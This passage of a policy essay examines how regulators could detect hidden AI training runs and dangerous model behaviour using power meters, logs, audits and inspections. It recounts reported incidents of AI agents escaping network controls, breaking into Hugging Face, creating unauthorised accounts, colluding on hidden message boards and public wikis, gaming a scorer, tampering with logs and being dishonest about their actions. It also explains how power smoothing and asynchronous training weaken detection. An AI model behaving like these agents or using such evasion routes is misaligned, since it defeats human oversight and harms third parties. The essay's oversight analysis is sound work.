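Companies have an innocent reason to remove the rhythm. Repeated swings of tens of megawatts stress the shafts of power-station generators and can damage them. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*, propose that a site's highest and lowest power should differ by no more than 10 MW in any five seconds. The limit would apply to variations between 0.1 and 55 Hz, which includes the detector's whole search range.

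Without smoothing, large clusters would far exceed this limit. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that the power draw of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW if each chip went from full power almost to idle. To comply, the operator would have to reduce the swing by 85%.

Tests by Kimpson and colleagues give a rough idea of how much that would harm detection. Removing half of the signal around the cadence lowered detection by no more than 2 percentage points, while removing at least 90% of it around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered detection to between 45% and 63%. An 85% reduction lies between these two cases. A 10 MW swing is still easy to measure, so detection would depend mainly on how much the rest of the building's power fluctuated at similar frequencies.

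How much of the rhythm remains also depends on the equipment. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a smoothing feature, but Choukse and colleagues calculate that it still allows swings of at least 20% of a chip's rated power. That is only a third less than the 30% in the simulation, so the detector might still work. At its strongest setting, the feature increased energy use by 10.5% in their simulation.

Energy storage can remove far more. The system that *EasyRider* describes turns an 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds, which would leave little trace of a one-second rhythm. NVIDIA builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks and plans the same for the GB200. Software can also smooth power use on existing machines. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company tested this way on real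 training jobs.

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they suggest two other places where a regulator could measure. A meter between the storage and the chips records the power before smoothing. A meter on the storage itself would also show the rhythm of training, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with it. Both work well if the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. If each rack has its own storage, the regulator has to measure inside the racks, though it could measure only a random sample of them, as with the current probes.

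A regulator could also ask operators for their own data, although it would be less trustworthy than readings from the regulator's own meter. Choukse and colleagues recommend that data centres continuously analyse their power for dangerous frequencies and reduce the load when they find any. An operator that did this would already be producing spectra like those the detector needs.

Grid rules can also help the regulator. ERCOT would regularly review the power of large sites to enforce the limit, and would need high-resolution instruments such as PMUs (Zhang and Rose, 2026, *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*). So although the limit would weaken the signal, enforcing it would produce more recordings in which a regulator could look for that signal.

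### Training without a steady rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated conventional training, in which all the chips synchronise at every step. Reinforcement learning is less regular, but none of the published power measurements described above covers it, so its effect on the rhythm can only be inferred from how it works. The chips spend longer generating longer attempts. They then adjust the parameters, which requires them to exchange results as they do in pretraining.

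If the same chips alternate between these two activities, the cadence will probably come in bursts. The detector's score is an average over 36 frames, so a line present in only nine of them adds about a quarter as much to the score as a continuous one. A regulator might do better to search for short bursts. If the developer instead uses separate chips for the two activities, the chips that adjust the parameters could keep a steady rhythm while the others add irregular noise. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a comparable mixture, in which a training run drew half of the metered power and unrelated work drew the rest. All three detection methods found the run every time. In reinforcement learning, however, the chips that adjust the parameters could account for much less than half of the power. A regulator could not yet rely on a building meter to confirm a pause in a reinforcement learning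 run, like OpenAI's.

The rhythm can persist when training is spread across several sites. If the sites exchange results at every step, they all have to wait for the slowest chip at any site, so their power use should rise and fall at the same rate. Zhang and Rose warn grid planners that several large sites may produce such correlated swings. If the regulator sees the rhythm at two sites speed up and slow down at the same moments, the sites are probably working on one run. To compare them, it would need recordings with synchronised clocks, which the draft NERC standard requires.

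If a training run is split across sites that exchange results only occasionally, the chips within each site still synchronise at every step, so each site's power draw has its own rhythm. A meter could then detect training at each site but would not show that the sites were training the same model. To add up the run's computation, the regulator would need network traffic or job records from every site.

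The hardest case is asynchronous training, in which the chips do not wait for one another. Kimpson and colleagues represented it with a simulated run whose rhythm drifted and slipped strongly, and the three detection methods found the run in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings. That run still had some rhythm, so training with no common schedule could be harder to detect.

Choukse and colleagues note that developers have mostly avoided asynchronous training because it can make the model less accurate or slower to learn. But they also urge software designers to explore less synchronised methods to protect the grid. If developers find such a method that trains models equally well, they will have good reason to adopt it even if they aren't trying to hide training, and a building meter will become less useful for detecting it.

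## Which anomalies would suggest danger and not only size?

A power meter or chip counter can reveal undeclared training, but it can't show whether the model is dangerous. An anomaly suggests danger when it conflicts with a rule about what the model may do or about the safeguards around it. Most such anomalies barely affect a building's power draw, but they appear in network logs, which list the connections computers make, and in security logs, which list events such as logins, new accounts and permission changes.

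### Six anomalies and what could explain them

Each anomaly in the table has ordinary explanations, so the last column gives a second record that would help a regulator choose between them. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its transcript records its reasoning and actions.

| Anomaly | Innocent explanations | Unsafe condition it bears on | Second record |
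|---|---|---|---|
| Training rhythm at a site declared as inference | Testing a model in large batches; permitted fine-tuning; other periodic computing | Undeclared run | Job records and chip-counter readings for the same hours |
| Chip-hours with no matching job | Failed hardware; abandoned experiments; inefficient jobs | Undeclared or understated run | The compute provider's bills; outside sensors that show whether the chips were active |
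| Activity after a pause order | Inference for customers; safety tests that the order allows | Run that continues during a pause | Dated list of saved copies of the model, and of the jobs that used them |
| Outbound connections from a network that should have none | Software updates; wrongly configured servers; remote maintenance | Model outside its permitted bounds; missing safeguard | Transcripts of the agents running at that moment |
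| Programs or accounts that no person started | Automatic scheduling; maintenance scripts | Model outside its permitted bounds | Record of who approved each change |
| Gaps in monitoring data | Broken sensors; full disks; planned maintenance | Any of the five; missing safeguard if the rules require monitoring | Independent meter readings; a maintenance notice from before the gap |

The second record should come from a different source where possible. For example, a regulator that doubts a developer's job records can't use those same records to check them.

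Unexplained chip-hours are only indirect evidence of danger, because a developer that conceals a run may also have avoided the tests and safeguards that the rules require. An unexplained connection or account could mean that a model or a human intruder is already acting where nobody permitted it. Even a little traffic could be serious, because an agent can do damage with a few short messages.

### A training run that reached the internet

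Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) recounts OpenAI's report of an incident on 20 September 2026. An agent in training was working on a task that involved finding information about the writer of a blog post, and it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web to search. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the request. The agent then found a gap in those controls, sent the chatbot a test question, received an answer, and sent 18 more questions.

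OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, the month before, OpenAI had said that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

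A power meter would not have shown the breach, because the chips were training, as OpenAI intended, and a few short questions would not have noticeably changed the building's load. A log of connections leaving the training network could have shown it, if the log covered that kind of traffic and the regulator knew that the run should be offline. An alarm based on data volume would probably have missed it, so the regulator would have had to compare each destination with a list of permitted ones.

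OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models with no live internet access as the responsible approach. If a regulator required this, any connection from a training network to the live internet would be an anomaly, however little data it carried.

The meter could still have recorded when the run stopped, provided the run used most of the site's power. A regulator that also knew the time of the alert could have calculated the delay without relying on the developer's account. Reading the training code would have been less informative. OpenAI says its scoring procedure already penalised this behaviour correctly, so inspectors would have found that safeguard in place, but the company decided not to resume training the model.

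OpenAI also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. As with any partial pause, the regulator would have needed job records to confirm it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes warning signs that began almost eight weeks before it understood what had happened:

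| Date in 2026 | Trace | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Incident-response leaders were still unaware of the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A failed internal service with an unauthorised account on it | Monitoring systems | Staff took the service offline; testing resumed on 7 July |
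| 16 July | A break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts and permissions | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in on 20 July |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and by then Hugging Face had published its account of the compromise.

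Several anomalies from the first table occurred. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut down six groups of programs that models had started. The scan on 27 June was harder to interpret, since scanning a network is normal behaviour in a hacking test. Staff correctly traced it to the test and decided that the test could continue. A list of the machines the agents were allowed to touch would have given staff a clearer basis for that decision.

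A regulator's physical instruments would have been of little use. The agents were doing inference, so a detector for undeclared training would not have flagged them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages on the agents' shared board at more than 70,000, but the board was inside OpenAI's network, so a log at the site's outer boundary would not have recorded them. The log might have recorded connections to Hugging Face, but many AI developers also use Hugging Face for legitimate work. The regulator would have needed OpenAI's internal security alerts to see the earlier signs. With the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, it could have asked why it was safe to resume testing on 7 July.

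The attack happened during a test, but the behaviour behind it had developed in training. OpenAI later reviewed the transcripts of one training run and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages at a fairly constant rate overall, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. The scoring procedure had rewarded some of this behaviour because it led to correct answers. A regulator could have learned of the trend before July only if somebody had been counting these cases during training.

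OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not running in the July tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident. The September breach is better evidence of how fast the monitors work, because it was a new case and they were running during it.

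### When the logs themselves are in doubt

In July, the agents themselves could have falsified records, not only an operator. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the finding that agents worked for days on ways to make the test's scorer accept cheating and tried to tamper with logs.

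Accounts differ on how far the tampering went. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different copies of the records. Either way, a regulator should not treat a transcript as complete just because it reads plausibly.

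OpenAI recommends storing transcripts on systems where nobody can change an entry after writing it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. As a second safeguard for sensitive workloads, the last stage of OpenAI's monitoring compares transcripts with network logs and other telemetry, according to Diario TI. If the network log contains a connection that is missing from the transcripts, either the transcripts are incomplete or something other than the agent made the connection.

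The choice of dates can also limit what outsiders learn, even from reliable logs. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), though Redwood Research (2026) gives the start of the period as 26 June in the web version of its findings. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI's internal team first saw the forbidden activity. METR has since called for independent investigations that would also examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

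The shutdown is a small example of activity after a pause. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model and its close relatives was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and stopped one more saved version, which was handling little traffic. Nothing suggests that anyone had concealed it. A building meter would barely have registered it, but a complete list of saved copies, checked against running jobs, should have revealed it on the first day. A halt to pretraining would be easier to see from outside. Anthropic, for example, has said it delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

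### Unusual traffic and permitted connections

In another case that July, network data worked well as a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an OpenAI model's hacking ability when the model began to use real accounts and services outside the test. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. OpenAI says that AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. A regulator with the same network data could have seen the transfers, but would have needed the test's rules to know they were unauthorised.

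This method works less well when an agent has permission to use the internet. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes agents working on a web-research benchmark with supposedly controlled web access. They discovered that they could edit public wikis, and they exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. Four outside researchers found the messages. Visits to a wiki are normal in web research, so a list of permitted destinations might not have triggered an alarm. The regulator would have needed a more detailed log or the agents' transcripts to distinguish reading a page from editing it.

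Agents that searched American government websites over the summer raised the same difficulty. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that some of them went beyond their instructions by taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that attempt.

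For such cases, the logs of the websites that agents visit may be more useful than those of the data centre. A website's owner can see an attempted break-in but may not know whose agent made it. A regulator that received the owner's complaint could ask the developers it supervises whether their agents were connected to the site at the time.

### Capabilities, deception and weak safeguards

Even complete network and security logs show only what a model has done so far. To find out what it could do, a regulator has to rely on evaluations, which give the model tasks and measure how well it performs. The July test had 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task that a model cannot complete can therefore reveal how it behaves when it is stuck, which a score for correct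 answers would not show.

Results depend heavily on test conditions. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that it uses in its public products, their tendency to compromise computer systems during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold. If a result looked reassuring, a regulator would need to know whether the developer had used those protections in the test and whether they would also be in place during training.

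Evaluations can also miss problems that appear only over longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

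A meter cannot detect deception either. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking for permission. It was worse in both respects than its predecessor.

Regulators can detect deception from transcripts while models still write their intentions down. In July, the agents' recorded reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Regulators cannot count on this in future, because InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds models harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping a model's reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to hide it.

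A missing safeguard usually produces no anomaly, because a monitor that was never installed sends no alerts and leaves no gap in its data. Monitoring by other AI models is a partial exception, because it uses computation of its own. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's estimate that its system adds 20% to the inference computation it monitors. If a reinforcement learning run uses 10 million chip-hours to generate attempts, and the developer claims to monitor all of them with a similar system, its computing records should include about 2 million chip-hours of monitoring. If they include only 200,000, the developer may have a system that uses much less computation, or it may be monitoring only a small part of the run. The estimate is one company's own figure, so the difference would justify questioning the developer but would not be enough for a finding against it.

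### Safety cases for training

A regulator needs a written account of the safeguards before it can check whether the records contradict that account. In other industries where failures can kill people, companies provide this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

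OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 29 September 2026, nine days after the internet breach. They cover only reinforcement learning and rest on three kinds of protection, as The Indian Express explains:

- alignment training, which includes removing faulty tasks and penalising models that exploit their test environment;
- containment, which includes attacking the company's own systems with its models to find gaps;
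- monitoring, with an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause before a run causes harm.

OpenAI has called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It has since required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. According to OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A regulator would want to see the argument that a model is safe as well as the company's verdict on it.

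The safety case for the September run shows how a written claim helps. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The breach disproved the assumption about access, while the alert supported the one about monitoring. Without the safety case, an outsider who saw the connection in a log might have taken it for routine traffic. The table pairs these two claims, and three others that a regulator could require, with records that might contradict them:

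| Claim in the safety case | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the live internet | Log of connections leaving the training network |
| Monitoring detects any attempt that succeeds | Network log compared with the list of alerts |
| A serious alert stops the run within a stated time | Alert times compared with job records, or with a power meter if the run dominates the site |
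| Monitors cover every agent in training | Chip-hours spent on monitoring |
| Transcripts are complete | Unalterable copies compared with the network log |

These comparisons test only for failures that somebody anticipated. OpenAI's security measures before July did not account for agents in separate tests working together, so a safety case written in June would probably have contained no claim about it. The regulator therefore has to read the case critically, and developers have to revise it after each incident. The claims also need to be specific enough for records to disprove, such as "an alert reaches a person within 30 minutes" rather than "the run has adequate monitoring".

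The regulator must also decide which runs need a safety case. A compute threshold could pick out the largest runs, but OpenAI has proposed that companies should prove their safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores either. A compute threshold would be the more practical first filter because a regulator can check a computing total against a provider's records.

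### What staff know

Employees may know about an incident long before outsiders do. OpenAI confirmed the agents' use of a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Knowledge of an incident can also fail to spread inside a company, as happened after an OpenAI team noticed the message board in May.

A regulator can learn more from a staff report and data-centre logs together than from either alone. An employee can explain that a test had no monitoring or that a manager ignored an alert, but may be mistaken or have a grievance. Logs can show when a connection took place, but not why nobody acted on it. If the employee names the system and the week, the regulator can order the company to keep a small set of logs that it might otherwise delete, and compare them with the safety case for that run.

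## How often would an alarm be wrong, and what should follow one?

Very few data centres are likely to be hiding a training run on any given day. Even an accurate detector could therefore raise more false alarms than true ones, because almost all the data centres it checks would be hiding nothing. A regulator's response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much harm a wrong response would do.

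### The arithmetic of rare events

The building-meter detector wrongly flags about 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 of them, so each innocent site would produce about three false flags a day. A regulator watching 50 such sites would receive about 144 a day. If each took an hour to check, the regulator would need 18 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

The day-long test, which combines the evidence from many windows, is far more practical. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it raised an alarm on 3 of 2,000 innocent days, or 0.15%, and caught 87% of the best-hidden runs. Suppose that one site-day in 10,000 contains hidden training, where a site-day is one site watched for one day. A million site-days would produce:

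true alarms: 100 × 0.87 = 87

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.0015 ≈ 1,500

share of alarms that are true: 87 ÷ (87 + 1,500) ≈ 5%

Three false alarms are too few to fix the rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.44%, which would put the share of true alarms anywhere between 15% and 2%. How common hidden training is matters even more:

| Site-days with hidden training | True alarms per million site-days | False alarms per million site-days | Share of alarms that are true |
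|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,700 | 1,485 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 870 | 1,499 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 1,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,500 | 0.6% |

Nobody knows which row is right. With 50 sites, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one hidden 90-day run about every 49 years, which may be too optimistic. One every five years would mean a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

The regulator's workload hardly depends on the answer. Fifty innocent sites would produce about 27 false alarms a year, roughly one a fortnight, which a small team could investigate. These figures assume the regulator restarts the test each day. If it let the score accumulate, months of ordinary inference would push it so low that a training run starting later could take a long time to raise an alarm.

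Innocent work that resembles training could cause far more false alarms than chance does. If one innocent site-day in 100 included a load with a training-like rhythm, and every such load set off the alarm, there would be about 11,500 false alarms per million site-days instead of 1,500. Fewer than 1% of alarms would then be true. Repeated alarms at one site would not be conclusive either, because Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility could be correlated, for example through a background load that persists for weeks.

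### What a second signal adds

Suppose the regulator acts only when a second signal confirms the meter's alarm, and that this signal detects 90% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of days without one. If its errors are independent of the meter's, it confirms 78 of the 87 true alarms but only 15 of the 1,500 false ones, so 84% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the regulator then catches 78% of hidden runs instead of 87%.

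The improvement depends heavily on that independence. If some of the meter's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second signal, the result is much worse:

| Share of the meter's false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left per million site-days | Share of remaining alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 84% |
| 10% | 164 | 32% |
| 50% | 758 | 9% |
| All | 1,500 | 5% |

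Servers that only read prompts could set off false alarms from both a building meter and a current probe, so agreement between the two would not rule out an error. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published probe classifiers to new recordings, one classifier labelled every window of prompt reading as training.

A better second signal would be one that fails for different reasons, such as a compute provider's bills or a report from an employee. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another, a device that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device stores a timestamp and a hash, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the stored codes. An honest company reading prompts on a regular schedule could pass this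 check even if its power draw looked suspicious. But the device exists only as a schematic design.

### A graded response

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a cheap question. The regulator can then move to more intrusive steps as the evidence grows, provided it has the legal authority for each:

| Step | Evidence needed | What the step could establish | Cost if the site is innocent |
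|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the alarm with the declaration | One alarm | Whether a declared job explains it | A little of the regulator's time |
| Ask for job records | An alarm that the declaration does not explain | Which jobs ran in those hours | Some staff time, and disclosure of business details |
| Interview staff | Missing or inconsistent records | Who started a job, and why | Lost working time and strained relations |
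| Visit the site | Two independent records that conflict with the operator's account | Whether the chips, meters and cables match the records | Disruption and a security risk |
| Re-run part of the declared work | Continuing doubt that a declared job ran as described | Whether the declared data and code produce the claimed result | Computing time, and exposure of code and data to the checking machine |
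| Order a pause | Strong independent evidence of a violation, or immediate danger | Nothing by itself, but it stops the run while inspectors investigate | Delay to the whole run |

Halting an innocent run is by far the most expensive mistake in the table. Stopping 100,000 chips for a week wastes 16.8 million chip-hours, worth about $34 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A regulator that ordered a week's pause after every meter alarm would halt about 17 innocent runs for each hidden one, costing roughly $580 million. If it waited for the independent second signal, it would halt about one innocent run for every five hidden ones.

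Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, H the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of halting an innocent run. A pause is worth ordering when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

H has to be nearly 20 times C when p is 5%, but only about a fifth of C when p is 84%. The regulator can't decide by the formula alone, because nobody can estimate H with much confidence, but the formula shows why the same alarm could justify a phone call and not a shutdown.

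A developer can normally resume from a saved copy of the model, so a pause delays training without losing the progress already made. The regulator can limit the disruption further by stopping only the suspicious job and leaving inference for customers running.

An inquiry could also take too long. The 100,000-chip cluster could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a six-week inquiry might end after the model was complete. Shavit points out that anyone can then copy the model's parameters without being detected. Each step therefore needs a deadline, and a refusal to cooperate should be grounds for the next step.

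If a log shows a model acting outside its permitted bounds, such as a training agent contacting the live internet, as in OpenAI's September incident, the regulator should instead want the run stopped first and explained afterwards. Such a log is more specific evidence than a power reading, and a three-hour stop would take up only 0.4% of the cluster's chip-hours for the month.

### Re-running declared work

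A power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place, but inspectors can check by repeating some of it. Baker and colleagues ask separately whether running the declared work produces the claimed results and whether anyone could have made a convincing declaration without doing the work.

Under Shavit's scheme, chips would save snapshots to compare with the re-run. Each snapshot would cover only the part of the model that its chip holds. The firmware would briefly freeze the chip at a random moment, so that the operator could not prepare, and record a hash of the snapshot. The developer's transcript of the run would also include full copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved at regular intervals.

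Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They load the first of each pair, repeat the training steps that followed, and compare the result with the second. The segment passes if:

distance between the stored and re-run parameters < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because tiny differences in how chips calculate make a re-run's results diverge from the original, even when the training record is truthful. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact repetition is difficult on systems optimised for speed, and that forcing it can raise costs or alter the training. Re-running therefore has its own false-alarm rate. Loosening the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more false records pass.

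*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, shows how to stop a developer from preparing only the segments it expects inspectors to examine. The scientist first commits to the checkpoints by publishing a hash of them. A random number that did not exist at that moment then selects the segments to re-run. If 5% of the segments are false, a check of 60 segments would find at least one with a probability of:

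1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour running tests that take little compute on every segment, to guard against records pieced together from different runs.

Inspectors also have to find chips that took part in the run. Over a monitoring period of T days, Shavit's formula for the number to inspect comes to:

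s ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln[1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T))]

Here p is the desired chance of success, q is the share of chips used in the run, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. With 100,000 H100s, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP completed in 30 days would need at least 3.8% of the chips. If each chip took one snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors would have to examine 63 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year, for a 90% chance of success. The guarantee applies only to runs that continue to about twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation.

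One inspector could manage that if, as Shavit assumes, each checks at least 1,000 chips a year. He estimated that ten million faster chips worldwide would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

Developers will not want inspectors to see their code and data. Shavit proposes that developers load these onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The regulator would receive only hashes before the check and the result afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls building such infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. It should be easier within one country, where either the company or the regulator can go to court if the other breaks the terms.

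The method still has serious gaps. Researchers have defeated early versions of the checks, and Shavit does not prove that a well-resourced developer could not forge a record. He suggests that developers commit to their training data before a run, but sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. Committing after each stage, as in *SciCheck*, might help. Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work took place, so inspectors need the chip-hour accounts to look for undeclared work.

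How often a regulator can do this will depend on the storage and computing time it takes. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, and chips lose time whenever they stop for a snapshot. Shavit observes that developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, and recommends looking for less exact checks that use fewer resources and could trigger the more demanding ones.

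### Lessons from banks, power plants and nuclear reactors

American banks must report transactions they suspect of involving crime. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A survey published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, covered 19 banks. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or 4% of the alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If those shares are typical, about one alert in 600 leads to an inquiry.

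Banks can handle so many false alerts because clerks dismiss most of them without passing them on. An AI regulator could also use inexpensive checks to screen alerts, and should tell providers which reports proved useful, so that providers don't report everything to protect themselves. But banks can improve their detectors using data from millions of customers and many confirmed crimes. A compute provider serves only a few frontier developers, and there is no comparable record of hidden training runs to learn from.

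The US federal acid rain programme shows one way to handle missing data. It requires power plants to measure sulphur dioxide continuously and report hourly figures. Because the plant owns the monitor, the rules require daily calibration and regular comparison with a separate reference method. The two measurements may normally differ by no more than 10%. When data are missing, the plant must fill the gap with an assumed value, which becomes less favourable to the plant the less reliable its monitor has been. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the highest concentration it could emit.

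An AI regulator could treat missing chip records as hours of heavy use, which would give operators a reason to repair their meters. The comparison with sulphur dioxide fails for penalties, because a tonne of the gas does the same kind of damage whatever the plant was generating power for, whereas computation can be harmless. At 60% utilisation, a two-day gap at the 100,000-chip cluster would count as more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would have good reason to ask about such a gap, but it should not penalise an inference site for unlawful training because a sensor broke.

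The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, or more than 100 people across 54 plants. They can walk around without an appointment and notice problems that nobody would put in a report. The commission normally limits each inspector to seven years at one plant so that they don't become too close to the people they oversee.

Being on site helps inspectors less at a data centre than at a nuclear plant, because a dangerous training run looks the same as a safe one and most of the evidence is in logs, code and messages. Nuclear inspectors also have established measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. AI inspectors have no agreed equivalent, and the system they oversee changes with every new model.

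### Continuous supervision and the people it needs

Regulators supervise large banks more closely than the reports alone would suggest, and some writers on AI policy want the same for frontier developers. Under dedicated continuous supervision, a permanent team would follow each company and could demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff at any time. The team would receive routine data continuously and examine particular subjects in depth when something looked wrong. Peter Wills, who has argued for this kind of supervision, would also let supervisors delay, modify or reverse a model's release.

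The case for it is that a company can learn to meet fixed reporting requirements without becoming safer, and that a model used internally can cause harm between annual inspections. A team that already knew a developer's normal schedule could also dismiss many false alarms quickly, because it would recognise a planned evaluation or a familiar fault.

In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for three to six frontier developers would total 45 to 120 people. The regulator could fund them through fees on the developers. Together, the staff would need to understand machine learning, electrical measurement, computer forensics and interviewing. Pay may be a bigger problem than headcount, since the developers want to hire many of the same people.

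That competition creates a risk of capture, in which supervisors start to serve the company's interests. They may hope for a job there, or come to share its outlook after years of daily contact. Rotating supervisors and limiting where they can work afterwards can help, though the team loses some expertise. Supervisors also depend on the company to select and organise material, because there is far more than they could read, and company staff can still talk without them present. These are reasons to keep independent meters and to have someone outside the team review its decisions. If frontier training spread to dozens of companies, the regulator could probably afford such teams only for the largest.

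### The evaluators that companies pledged to embed

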